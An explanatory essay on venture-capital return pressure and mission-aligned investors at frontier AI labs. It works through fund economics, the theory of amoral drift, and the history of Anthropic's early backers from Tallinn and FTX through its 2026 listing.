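# Mission-aligned investors and venture-capital return pressure at frontier AI developers

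## What is return pressure, and what makes an investor mission-aligned?

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training these models costs far more than a young company earns, so a lab without a wealthy parent company has to sell shares to investors. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors by March 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*. Most such investors expect a large profit, but a lab's founders may think some ways of earning it are harmful, such as a military contract with no limits on autonomous weapons or the early release of a model that can break into computer networks.

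One proposed remedy is for a lab to choose its investors carefully. The argument is that backers who care about the lab's stated purpose, and who answer to nobody else because they invest their own wealth, can let it turn the work down and accept the smaller profit. Understanding where the pressure from ordinary investors comes from helps in judging this argument.

### How a venture fund works

Young technology companies often raise money from venture capital funds, which mostly invest other people's money. That money comes from outside backers called limited partners, typically pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions. The fund's managers, called general partners, choose which companies to invest in.

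Limited partners commit a sum to a fund, and the general partners call for it in instalments, most of it within three to five years, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025). A fund usually lasts about ten years. According to the NYU Entrepreneurial Institute (2025), which advises student founders, a fund usually makes new investments in its first two to four years, then puts more money into the companies that are doing well. By year eight, the general partners may prefer a quick sale to waiting longer for a company to grow.

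General partners typically earn a yearly fee of about 2% of the committed money, plus 20% of the fund's profit, called carried interest. On a $100 million fund, the fee is $2 million a year, enough to pay salaries and rent, but the large earnings come from carried interest. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) points out that general partners share in the gains but not the losses, so a riskier portfolio can be worth more to them even when its average return is no higher. They also have to raise the next fund, usually well before the current one has finished, from limited partners who will ask what the last one paid out.

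### Why a few companies have to pay for the rest

Startup returns are extremely uneven. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reports figures from Horsley Bridge, a limited partner in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the investments had produced about 60% of the returns. The big winners, meaning investments that returned more than ten times what the fund had paid, returned around 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in the very best funds. The very best funds also lost money on individual companies more often than the good ones did.

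*Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (CFA Institute, 2026), by Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship who also runs a small fund, illustrates the mechanism with a hypothetical portfolio of 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, twenty-five return 1.8 times the money, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. (Shane gives the total as $260 million, but the listed returns add up to $217 million.) The top five companies bring in $122 million. The other ninety-five bring in $95 million, exactly what they cost, so the fund's whole profit before fees comes from the top five.

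Shane instead concludes from the example that fund managers should work on avoiding losers and paying lower prices, since there is little evidence that anyone can get better at finding the outliers. That may well be sound advice about which companies to buy, but it matters much less to a company that a fund already owns and that looks like one of the five.

Suppose a $100 million fund owns 10% of such a company. If the company sells for $200 million, the fund collects $20 million and still has to recover the other $80 million of its backers' money from other investments. For this stake alone to pay back the fund, the company would have to sell for $1 billion. A business that would make its founders rich and serve its customers well for decades can therefore be close to a disappointment for the fund.

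Return pressure is the push on a company to grow and then to sell itself or list its shares on a stock exchange. It arises from what the company's investors owe their own backers. In *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the law professor Elizabeth Pollman describes venture capitalists as caring less about any single loss than about missing an enormous win. They are therefore interested in rapid growth and in how and when a promising company sells or lists.

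Broughman and Wansley go further and argue that investors want *more* risk than founders do. A founder's wealth is in one company, but a fund that makes twenty equal investments can lose nineteen and still triple its money if the last returns sixty times its cost. They say investors therefore coax cautious founders into gambling, which leads some companies to hire without vetting, release unfinished products and neglect legal compliance. Their examples are firms such as Uber and WeWork, and it is an open question how far the pattern applies to AI labs, where an unfinished product might be a model released without enough testing.

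Return pressure can also lead investors to delay a listing. Broughman and Wansley discuss Good Technology, whose shareholders sued its venture-capital directors. The shareholders alleged that the directors had refused a listing because it would have earned them no carried interest, and had then held out for a sale at a higher price that never happened.

In late 2026 limited partners badly wanted cash. A week before Anthropic listed its shares, *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that almost no technology companies except a few giants could go public, and pension funds and endowments were going without the payouts they count on. At the end of the first week after Anthropic's listing, two venture firms, Menlo and Lightspeed, each held a stake worth $25 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026).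 Some of the largest public pension plans also stood to gain, as Hornstein had reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*. At least four venture firms were in line for ten times their money or more, but The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* describes them as holding on to their shares after the listing. This suggests that the ten-year limit on a fund is less strict than it sounds, at least while a stake looks likely to keep rising.

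### How investors press

An investor who wants a company to grow needs power over its decisions. Much of that power comes from the board of directors, which approves large contracts and changes of plan and can replace the chief executive. The firm that leads a funding round usually gets to appoint a director. Investors also negotiate consent rights, which are contractual vetoes over specific decisions, such as selling the company below a certain price.

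Then there are votes. A share ordinarily carries one, which its owner can use to elect directors or to approve a merger. A company can also issue non-voting shares, which entitle the owner to part of the profits and no say at all, or shares with extra votes, which usually go to founders. (Anthropic has a special class of shares for choosing most of its directors.)

When a company issues new shares, existing holders own a smaller percentage of it and have a smaller share of the votes. This is called dilution. An investor with 20 of a company's 100 shares owns 20% of it. If the company sells 25 new shares to somebody else, the investor's stake falls to 16%. The stake may well be worth more money, but it counts for less in a vote. Early investors often have the right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage, but this helps only if they can afford to, and funding rounds can be as large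 as the roughly $30 billion Anthropic raised in February 2026 alone.

Investors also influence founders' payoffs through preferred stock, which typically entitles investors to their original investment back before founders and employees receive anything. If investors paid $20 million for 40% of a company and it sells for $25 million, they take $20 million and everyone else shares $5 million. If it sells for $1 billion, they convert to ordinary shares and take their 40%, and everyone else shares $600 million. Founders therefore gain little from a modest success, and Broughman and Wansley think this is much of the reason investors like preferred stock.

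Venture investors can apply return pressure most directly by withholding further funding. They usually supply enough money for twelve to twenty-four months and then decide whether to supply more. An investor needs no voting or veto rights to refuse, and other investors tend to take a refusal as a warning.

Broughman and Wansley report that the share of startups whose boards venture capitalists controlled after the first major funding round fell from 37.3% to 10.1% between 2002 and 2017. Investors also replace founders less often now, and some firms promise never to do it. These changes count against the view that investors exert pressure by giving orders. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors no longer need control because they have an unspoken bargain with founders, who take big risks in return for job security, a chance to sell some shares early and a soft landing if the company fails.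 If they are right, counting board seats understates the pressure. Another explanation is that so much money has chased so few promising companies that investors gave up control to get in. In that case, a lab with many willing investors can risk annoying one of them. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and for any given lab a lot must depend on how badly it needs the next round.

Investors can exert pressure even before they own a stake. A prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, if it gave up its nonprofit status, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* recounts. The lab's head, Stella Biderman, declined the offer, which was worth more than thirty times the lab's annual budget.

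A company's legal form can give its directors some protection from return pressure. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which leaves the balancing to directors as long as they act with care and have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance; the public can't. The form therefore protects directors who refuse profitable work, but it places almost no legal constraint on accepting it. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that directors of ordinary companies already have much of the same protection.

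### Freedom and motive

The same chapter remarks in passing that only some wealthy individuals and institutions will be "able and willing" to invest for social ends. An investor can be either one without the other, though people who talk about sympathetic investors often conflate the two. Investors who use their own money are able in the sense that they have no limited partners who can demand a payout by year ten. A mission-aligned investor is willing to accept a lower return so that the company can keep to its stated purpose.

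A conventional venture fund has neither. Its partners may privately hold any view about AI, but they manage other people's money under a contract that rewards them for profit.

A billionaire who buys into a lab purely to get richer could wait thirty years for a return, or forgo it altogether, but has no wish to. This case is the strongest counterexample to the idea that having no limited partners is enough to make an investor mission-aligned.

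An impact fund picks companies for their social effects as well as their profits, but if it raises money from limited partners, it isn't free to sacrifice returns for its mission. One example is ex/ante, a venture firm that backs technology meant to give people more control over their data. According to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*, its limited partners include the Ford Foundation, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Chris Dixon, and a fund that invests in other funds. They presumably differ in how much profit they would give up for the cause, and unless its contracts say otherwise, the firm owes all of them a return. Limited partners can also push funds to give more weight to social effects. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* urges pension funds to write human-rights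 checks into their contracts with fund managers.

A foundation that invests its own endowment to further its charitable purpose can have both. The Ford Foundation, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, together put $5 million into Anthropic. But foundations also invest in ordinary venture funds as limited partners, and when they press those funds for payouts, they are a source of return pressure.

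Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, are not bound by the ten-year life of a typical venture fund. Singapore's GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, intends to stay invested after the listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). But a fund can be patient without sharing a company's mission. A sovereign fund still answers to a government, which normally wants the national savings to grow and may have its own views about what AI is for.

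Strategic investors are companies that invest partly for business reasons, like Microsoft in OpenAI or Google and Amazon in Anthropic. They have no limited partners, but they do have shareholders, and Microsoft's stock fell when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. They might accept a poor return on their shares in a lab if it buys enough of their computing power, which could be mistaken for mission alignment. Unlike venture funds, they can also withhold the computing power a lab depends on. A substantial part of Microsoft's investment is thought to have been credits for its own cloud computers, and Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

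An investor's freedom to accept low returns is fairly easy to check by asking whose money it is, but motive is much harder to establish. Elon Musk was an early funder of OpenAI when it was a nonprofit living on donations, later came to own a rival AI company, and in 2024 sued OpenAI for allegedly betraying its mission. Either a donor loyal to the mission or a competitor might bring that suit. Motives are also hard to judge when an investment succeeds. The three philanthropies' $5 million stake in Anthropic had already grown about thirtyfold before the company listed, so it is still unknown how low a return they would have accepted.

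## How could such an investor let a lab turn down revenue?

The case for mission-aligned investors has several steps, each of which depends on an assumption. It starts with a lab's choice of investors and ends with the lab refusing a contract.

1. An investor buys shares in the lab with their own money, so no limited partner can demand a payout. This assumes that nobody else can demand one either. An investor who borrowed to buy the shares has lenders to satisfy.
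2. The investor would accept a lower return to keep the lab to its purpose. The assumption is that this willingness lasts as the stake grows from millions to billions and the sacrifice grows with it.
3. The founders know this, so they don't expect to lose the investor's support if they turn work down. Here the lab has to be able to live on such investors' money, including at the next funding round. Otherwise the founders still have to please everyone else.
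4. A customer offers profitable work that the founders think is harmful. The investor has to agree with them about the harm, and an investor who mainly fears human extinction may not mind a military contract.
5. The founders refuse, and nobody reverses the decision. This assumes that the other shareholders, the staff and the suppliers either don't want to reverse it or can't.

The investor's wealth and character determine only the first two steps. The other three depend on other people, and founders who control the company might have refused the contract no matter who had invested.

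### Cash, votes, displacement and advice

An investor can help most directly by replacing the lost money. A lab that gives up $200 million a year in revenue also saves the cost of serving that customer, so somewhat less than $200 million a year in funding would leave it as well off. But once a lab has a venture fund's money, it can use that to get by without the contract too. The investor's sympathy matters more when the lab next needs to raise money.

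If the founders leave or change their minds, shareholders with enough votes can block a change of course by refusing to elect directors who would take the work. Votes are less useful for everyday decisions because shareholders rarely vote on a single contract. An investor with 5% of the votes can't block much alone, and one with non-voting shares can't block anything.

A mission-aligned investor can also take the place of a more demanding one. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first big funding round, told Semafor that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" but that the plan had failed (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). Displacement works if the lab is selling a fixed number of shares, because a more demanding investor can't buy the shares that the sympathetic investor has taken. If the lab issues more shares to meet demand,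 the sympathetic investor's money helps the lab grow without displacing anyone.

Investors can most easily influence a lab by giving advice, but founders are free to ignore it. Tallinn took no seat on Anthropic's board but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another early backer, attended board meetings as an observer without a vote. He now says that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, according to a New York Times report excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). In December 2026 Tallinn called for a halt to AI training, according to *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic has continued to train new models, which shows that early backers can lack the power to get what they want.

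### What a refusal costs each investor

Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year and investors value it at 20 times its revenue, or $400 billion. It refuses a contract worth $200 million a year. If investors still pay 20 times revenue, the lab is worth $4 billion less than it would have been, and a holder of 5% of the shares bears $200 million of that. (The sums resemble those in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, gives about $200 million for the contract, roughly 1% of annual revenue, and $380 billion for the company.)

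A 5% holder investing their own money will accept the refusal if it is worth more than $200 million to them, which is only 1% of a $20 billion stake.

If the holder is a venture fund, the fund also loses $200 million. General partners who take 20% of the profit bear $40 million of that, and their limited partners bear the other $160 million. So the general partners personally lose less than the own-money investor. Suppose the general partners as a group and the own-money investor would each pay $50 million to keep the lab's models out of a weapon. If the general partners counted only their own losses, they would back the refusal, while the own-money investor would oppose it.

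The general partners hesitate because the $160 million belongs to limited partners who never agreed to give it up. They also need those limited partners for the next fund, since a 2% yearly fee on a $2 billion fund comes to $400 million over ten years, ten times what the general partners lose on the contract. But limited partners who have seen a stake grow to $20 billion are unlikely to skip the next fund over 1% of it, so for a contract this small the type of investor may hardly matter.

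An investor with no limited partners therefore has no duty to outside backers, but it still bears the loss if a lab turns down revenue. A column in The Information made a similar distinction about Safe Superintelligence, a lab whose founders showed little interest in revenue. The column argued that if rich people wanted to fund the lab themselves, it was "their money to lose", but that public pension funds should worry if venture capitalists invested the funds' money in it.

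The calculation changes greatly if the refusal endangers half of the lab's revenue. This could happen if a government punished the lab by telling its other customers to stop using its products, or if the harmful product were the lab's main one. Investors might then also pay a lower multiple for the remaining revenue.

| | Fall in the lab's value | Own-money investor with 5% | General partners of a fund with 5% | Their limited partners |
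|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab refuses a $200 million contract | $4 billion | $200 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| Lab loses half its revenue | $200 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Lab loses half its revenue and the multiple falls to 10 | $300 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |

Even a one-in-ten chance of losing half the revenue, at an unchanged multiple, costs the 5% holder $1 billion on average, five times as much as the contract itself. If the loss occurred, someone would also have to replace up to $10 billion a year in cash. With stakes that large, an investor who cares only about the mission might tell the lab to take the contract, because a badly weakened lab could do little to advance the mission.

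These figures assume that the contract would have been renewed every year, it was about as profitable as the lab's other work, and the fund is far enough into profit for the 20% share to apply. They also assume that refusing has no effect on other sales, which may be too pessimistic. Mathews reports that Anthropic had a record day for sign-ups after the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI instead.

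### When shareholders should want less profit

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, worked out when a company's owners would want it to give up profit. They were responding to Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good causes to individuals and governments. They agree with him about charity, because shareholders can donate their dividends as easily as the company can donate its profits. They disagree when the profit and the harm come from the same act and shareholders can't easily undo the harm. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder worried about mass killings may achieve more by stopping the sales than by giving the profit to a gun-control campaign. Supplying a model for autonomous weapons seems to be a similar case.

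In their model, a company chooses between a "clean" action and a "dirty" one that earns more but damages outsiders. Each shareholder puts a weight on the damage, from 0 for someone who cares only about money to 1 for someone who minds a dollar of damage as much as a dollar of lost profit. A shareholder votes for the clean action if

weight > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ damage

Suppose the dirty action earns $150 and does $60 of damage, and the clean one earns $100 and does none. The clean action is better for society by $10, but a shareholder votes for it only if the weight they put on damage relative to profit is above 50/60, or five-sixths, so modestly ethical owners would vote for the dirty one.

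The size of the shareholding doesn't appear in the formula, because Hart and Zingales assume that somebody with 5% of the shares feels responsible for 5% of the damage. On that assumption, even an investor with a weight of 1 would support refusing the contract in the earlier example only if it did more than $4 billion of damage. An investor who weighed all of the damage against their own $200 million loss would support refusing it once the damage passed $200 million. People who invest in a lab because they fear a catastrophe presumably lean towards counting all of the damage.

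Competition complicates this, since a rival may do the work anyway. If there is a nine-in-ten chance of that, and the rival would do just as much damage, refusing prevents only a tenth of the damage on average. The damage would have to be ten times larger to justify the same sacrifice. This matters a great deal to an investor who wants to prevent harm, and much less to one who doesn't want to take part in it. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad that others would do anyway, and they leave the question open.

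They conclude that managers should serve shareholders' welfare, meaning everything shareholders care about, and should find out what that is by asking them to vote. They point out that nobody would object if a company's sole owner told its directors to earn less, and they see no reason why many owners shouldn't do the same. They want fund managers to consult their investors too. A venture fund could in principle do this, and if its limited partners agreed to let a lab turn down revenue, the general partners would no longer have a duty to oppose it. But many limited partners are pension funds, which would have to consult their own members.

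### Why ethical owners sell

Shareholders who would vote for the clean action may still sell the company to a buyer who will choose the dirty one. Hart and Zingales call the resulting push towards profit "amoral drift".

A bidder who cares only about money could make the clean company earn $150 instead of $100, so he offers $120 for all the shares. He says that if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders and pay them at a rate of only $110. A small shareholder does better by selling whether or not the bid succeeds. If it fails, they have sold at the $120 rate and can buy back at the $100 rate. If it succeeds, they have avoided the $110 rate. Their few shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so they feel hardly any responsibility for it. Everyone reasons this way, so the bidder gets the company even though its owners would have voted against him.

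No ethical bidder buys the dirty company to clean it up, because the bidder would pay $150 for a company worth $100 once clean. In the model, people feel responsible for harm they choose but not for harm they fail to stop, so the bidder would get nothing in return for the lost $50.

A lot depends on this account of conscience, which Hart and Zingales support with studies of people avoiding moral choices. In one, between 10% and 25% of households didn't answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might be calling. Such studies are fairly weak evidence about billionaires who invest in AI because it worries them.

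Hart and Zingales also consider other kinds of conscience. Suppose an investor who already owns 5% of the dirty company feels guilty about 5% of the damage it does. Even with a weight of 1, they would buy the rest and clean it up only if the damage exceeded $1,000, so drift mostly persists. Drift is much weaker among people who follow only rules they would want everyone to follow. They would refuse the $120 offer if their weight on the damage were above one-third, even knowing that their own shares wouldn't decide the outcome.

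Hart and Zingales acknowledge that the coercive bid is now rare in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it very hard to force out the remaining owners at a much lower price. Many companies also have a "poison pill", a defence that in effect makes a bidder win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because directors and fund managers wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price.

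Their theory is about companies with many small shareholders. Anthropic became one in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public in an $81 billion offering (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). But a bidder who bought up its ordinary shares still couldn't choose most of the directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, holds that right.

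Ethical owners can also lose control without selling any shares, because issuing new shares dilutes their stake. If they hold 60 of a company's 100 shares and it sells 50 new ones to other investors, their stake falls to 40% and they can be outvoted. This may happen sooner at a company known for refusing profitable work, because its shares sell for less. If a company worth $150 raises $50 by selling new shares, the buyers end up with a quarter of it. If the company were worth only $100, they would end up with a third.

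### Drift inside an AI lab

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applied the theory to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, when both were private. A private lab has few scattered shareholders who might sell to a bidder, so the chapter instead attributes drift to "superstakeholders", the essential employees and suppliers who own a share of the lab's future profits.

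Salaried employees usually want a stable employer, but shares give them a reason to prefer a gamble. In the year or so before OpenAI's staff sold some of their shares in February 2024, its valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion. In the example above, an engineer with 0.01% of the lab has $40 million in shares, and would lose $400,000 if the lab refused the $200 million contract and $20 million if it lost half its revenue. Unlike unhappy shareholders, who can vote or sell, engineers can leave together, and a cloud company can cut off the lab's computers.

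The chapter speculates that this is how Sam Altman got his job back in 2023 after OpenAI's board fired him. Employees who care about the mission could use the same threat to defend a decision to turn down revenue. Even if a lab's investors are all sympathetic, other people can still push it towards profit.

### How ethical owners could keep control

Hart and Zingales list several defences for a founder who wants the company to stay clean. Founders can keep shares with extra votes, or stagger the directors' terms so that a bidder can't replace them all at once. They can also write the mission into the company's charter, but Hart and Zingales doubt that this achieves much, because courts rarely overrule directors' business decisions. A board that picks its own like-minded successors may hold to the mission for longer, but it also protects incompetent managers. Some founders leave a large block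 of shares to a foundation, as the founder of the brewer Carlsberg did.

Hart and Zingales favour regular shareholder votes on broad policy. People tend to vote as if their vote might decide the matter, so a bidder can't exploit small shareholders' sense that their choice makes no difference. In *The New Corporate Governance*, they later noted that shareholders were pressing companies much more often on social and environmental issues, sometimes at the expense of market value. But voting protects a mission only while people who care about it hold most of the votes. A mission-aligned investor therefore helps most by holding on to voting shares and buying more whenever the company issues new ones.

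None of this deals with employees and suppliers. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter considers paying staff in shares that depend on the lab's safety record, but safety is hard to measure, and such awards typically run for three years while some of the dangers may take decades to appear. It also considers two unusual kinds of debt. One is a bond that the lab doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. The other is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone who had pushed them to do so. The lab could use the borrowed money to pay engineers and suppliers in cash instead of shares. But the lenders would earn little or nothing if the lab behaved well, and according to the chapter, the main obstacle would probably be a shortage of investors willing to accept that.

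## Who has backed frontier labs on these terms, and what did their money change?

Very few people have invested large sums in a frontier lab mainly because AI frightened them. Jaan Tallinn has been doing it longest. According to Semafor, he was sceptical of the dangers of AI until he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky in March 2009. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how advanced AI might go wrong. By 2023 Tallinn had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety.

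### Board seats at DeepMind and OpenAI

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, a London lab founded in 2010, and sat on its board, which gave him a vote on the lab's largest decisions. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. How Tallinn voted isn't public, but the sale ended whatever formal power he had, because Google then owned the shares and chose the directors. One sympathetic director can't stop a sale that the rest of the board and the other shareholders want, and a venture fund with a stake in a young lab will usually welcome an offer from a company like Google.

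The nearest comparison is OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit in 2017 and had no shares to sell. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy, through which Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give away his Facebook fortune, donated $30 million to OpenAI that year. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). A donation pays no return, so these donors had no financial reason to want OpenAI to earn anything. OpenAI still created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft while Karnofsky was a director. He may well have supported both moves, since donations couldn't keep up with the cost of training.

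Tallinn offered to fund safety research at OpenAI too, and met regularly with Dario Amodei, who then worked there, but Tallinn ended up giving OpenAI no money.

### Anthropic's first investors

Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million round led by Tallinn. Moskovitz, the investor James McClave, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks from technology, also took part. None of the investors named in the announcement was a conventional venture fund. Amodei welcomed "investors that support us in this mission" and said the company expected to focus on research for now.

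These investors weren't all worried about the same things, though. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired a US government commission whose report two months earlier had urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster. He didn't need limited partners, but there is little reason to think he would have wanted Anthropic to refuse military work.

The round gave its investors little formal power. Tallinn's candidate for the board, Luke Muehlhauser, had once run MIRI and by then worked at Open Philanthropy. He became a director and left the board in 2024. Moskovitz had only an observer's seat. The shares seem to have carried votes, but no contested vote from those years is publicly known. If the early backers changed anything inside the company, they probably did it by persuasion, which leaves little evidence.

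Tallinn said in 2023 that "Plan A failed". He was referring to the conduct of labs he had funded, not to being crowded out by less scrupulous investors. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and Anthropic and other labs he had funded didn't sign. (Anthropic said it never signs petitions.) Tallinn complained to Semafor of a "dissonance" between people's private concern and their avoidance of any public step to address it. By then he had displaced some money from investors who didn't care about safety, at least in the first round, but the people he had funded still did things he disagreed with.

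### FTX's shares without votes

In 2022, Anthropic announced a far larger second round of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, and so did two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. FTX supplied about $500 million, roughly 86% of the round and 71% of the total from both rounds. Anthropic, which had around 40 employees, planned to use the money to build computing infrastructure for large experiments.

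Bankman-Fried looked like an ideal example of an investor using his own money. He had no limited partners and was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members came to rank AI among the gravest risks. FTX took non-voting shares in Anthropic, so the founders gave up no control in exchange for the money.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers, whose deposits had paid for many of its investments. The argument for mission-aligned investors assumes that nobody else can demand the money back, but FTX's creditors could. The administrators who took over FTX had to raise as much cash as possible for those creditors, whatever the buyers of its assets thought about AI safety.

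Fortune reports that FTX sold part of its stake for $884 million in 2024, which went towards repaying customers. That sale covered about two-thirds of the shares, and a second one a few months later raised roughly $450 million more. According to court filings, the largest buyer in the first sale was an arm of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, which bought about $500 million of the shares. The second-largest buyer was Jane Street, a trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked.

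Two years after the investment, a foreign government's fund and a trading firm owned much of what had been the largest block of Anthropic shares held by a sympathetic investor. Because the shares had no votes, the change in ownership did little visible damage to Anthropic's independence. For the same reason, even an honest Bankman-Fried couldn't have used them to defend the mission if the founders had turned against it.

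### Would Anthropic have found the money anyway?

Whether any of this helped depends on what would have happened without the investments. Tallinn has said publicly that Anthropic would have been no harder to start without him and Moskovitz. He says the founders could have raised the same sum elsewhere, perhaps at a better price, but didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He points out that venture funds have financed several other companies started by people from OpenAI.

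Tallinn led the round and presumably knew who else was interested. His account also suits him, since it means he didn't help create a dangerous company that would otherwise not exist. The outside evidence mostly supports him. Amodei's team had worked on GPT-3, the best-known language model of its day. Inflection AI, another lab with famous founders and no product, raised $225 million in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Google had put $300 million into Anthropic by spring 2023, a few months after FTX's collapse, though by then ChatGPT had set off a rush to invest in AI labs. None of this proves that a venture fund would have offered $124 million in early 2021 to a company a few months old that planned to do research.

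If Tallinn is right about the price, the founders gave up extra equity to get the investors they preferred, and they must have expected something in return. Amodei's remark about concentrating on research suggests that they wanted time without pressure to sell a product, and Anthropic didn't open its chatbot Claude to customers until March 2023. Those two years are the most likely effect of the money. But founders who would turn away venture capital on principle might also have resisted venture capitalists on their board, in which case the investors deserve less of the credit.

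Even a small chance that Tallinn is wrong matters if the possible harm is human extinction. If there was a 5% chance that Anthropic would never have started without its first backers, they would be responsible, on average, for 5% of whatever harm and good it does.

Tallinn's reasoning also creates a problem if everyone follows it. When five worried investors each fund a fifth of a new lab because each thinks somebody else would fill the gap if they refused, each may be right, but together they have paid for the whole lab. Tallinn concedes that this is a fair criticism if people ought to judge policies instead of single acts. He connects it with functional decision theory, under which a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way.

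The concession came in a discussion of Wei Dai, a computer engineer and writer on decision theory who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai doesn't accept the argument. Dai thinks people reason so differently that one person's choice has very little bearing on anyone else's. The argument also holds only if the five investors were the lab's only realistic source of money. If venture funds would have supplied the whole sum, the lab would still exist even if all five had refused. So Tallinn's defence depends almost entirely on what venture capitalists would have done in 2021, which nobody can now check.

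### Approval

Dai's other reasons for declining included not wanting to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety, and not wanting to take part in work that Dai thinks makes a catastrophe more likely.

In a boom, money is much easier to replace than the good opinion of people known for worrying about AI. That good opinion mattered to Anthropic because most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). A researcher who was unsure about joining might have been somewhat reassured to see Tallinn and Moskovitz among the investors. Tallinn thinks it plausible that their names helped with hiring, but he isn't sure. He says the question of approval made him hesitate at the time, and that he discussed it with Yudkowsky and with Nate Soares of MIRI before investing. He still doesn't think the world would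 obviously be better if he had declined.

This seems to be the critics' best point. If Tallinn is right that the money was replaceable, then the endorsement may be the main thing he and Moskovitz added, and it helped the lab grow whether or not it made the lab safer.

In the run-up to the listing, some prominent figures in AI safety broke openly with Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

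### One more competitor

Tallinn had misgivings about competition from the start. He told Semafor that it was "great to have this safety-focused thing" but also "proliferation", since another lab might make all the labs go faster.

Anthropic argues that a careful lab's commercial success creates a "race to the top", because other labs then have to compete with it on safety. Anthropic has become a serious competitor, with more than 5,000 employees and a market value of around $1 trillion. It is much harder to tell whether it has made its rivals more careful or just faster, because OpenAI and Google were already racing each other and would have been under pressure to release products even without Anthropic.

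The idea of a race to the top also complicates the case for sympathetic investors. The strategy works only if Anthropic keeps up with the other labs, which takes enormous revenue. An investor who believes in it therefore has a reason to want growth, even with no limited partners to pay.

### Do investors keep quiet?

Dai also feared becoming biased in Anthropic's favour, in thought as well as in speech. Critics have raised the same worry about everyone with a financial interest in the company.

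Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two best-known early backers, have both voiced concerns publicly. In 2023 Tallinn called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but added that he wasn't sure it, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that labs can use for training. Moskovitz has also said that the labs should slow down. But both are billionaires who can risk annoying a company, and nobody can know how many criticisms other shareholders have kept to themselves.

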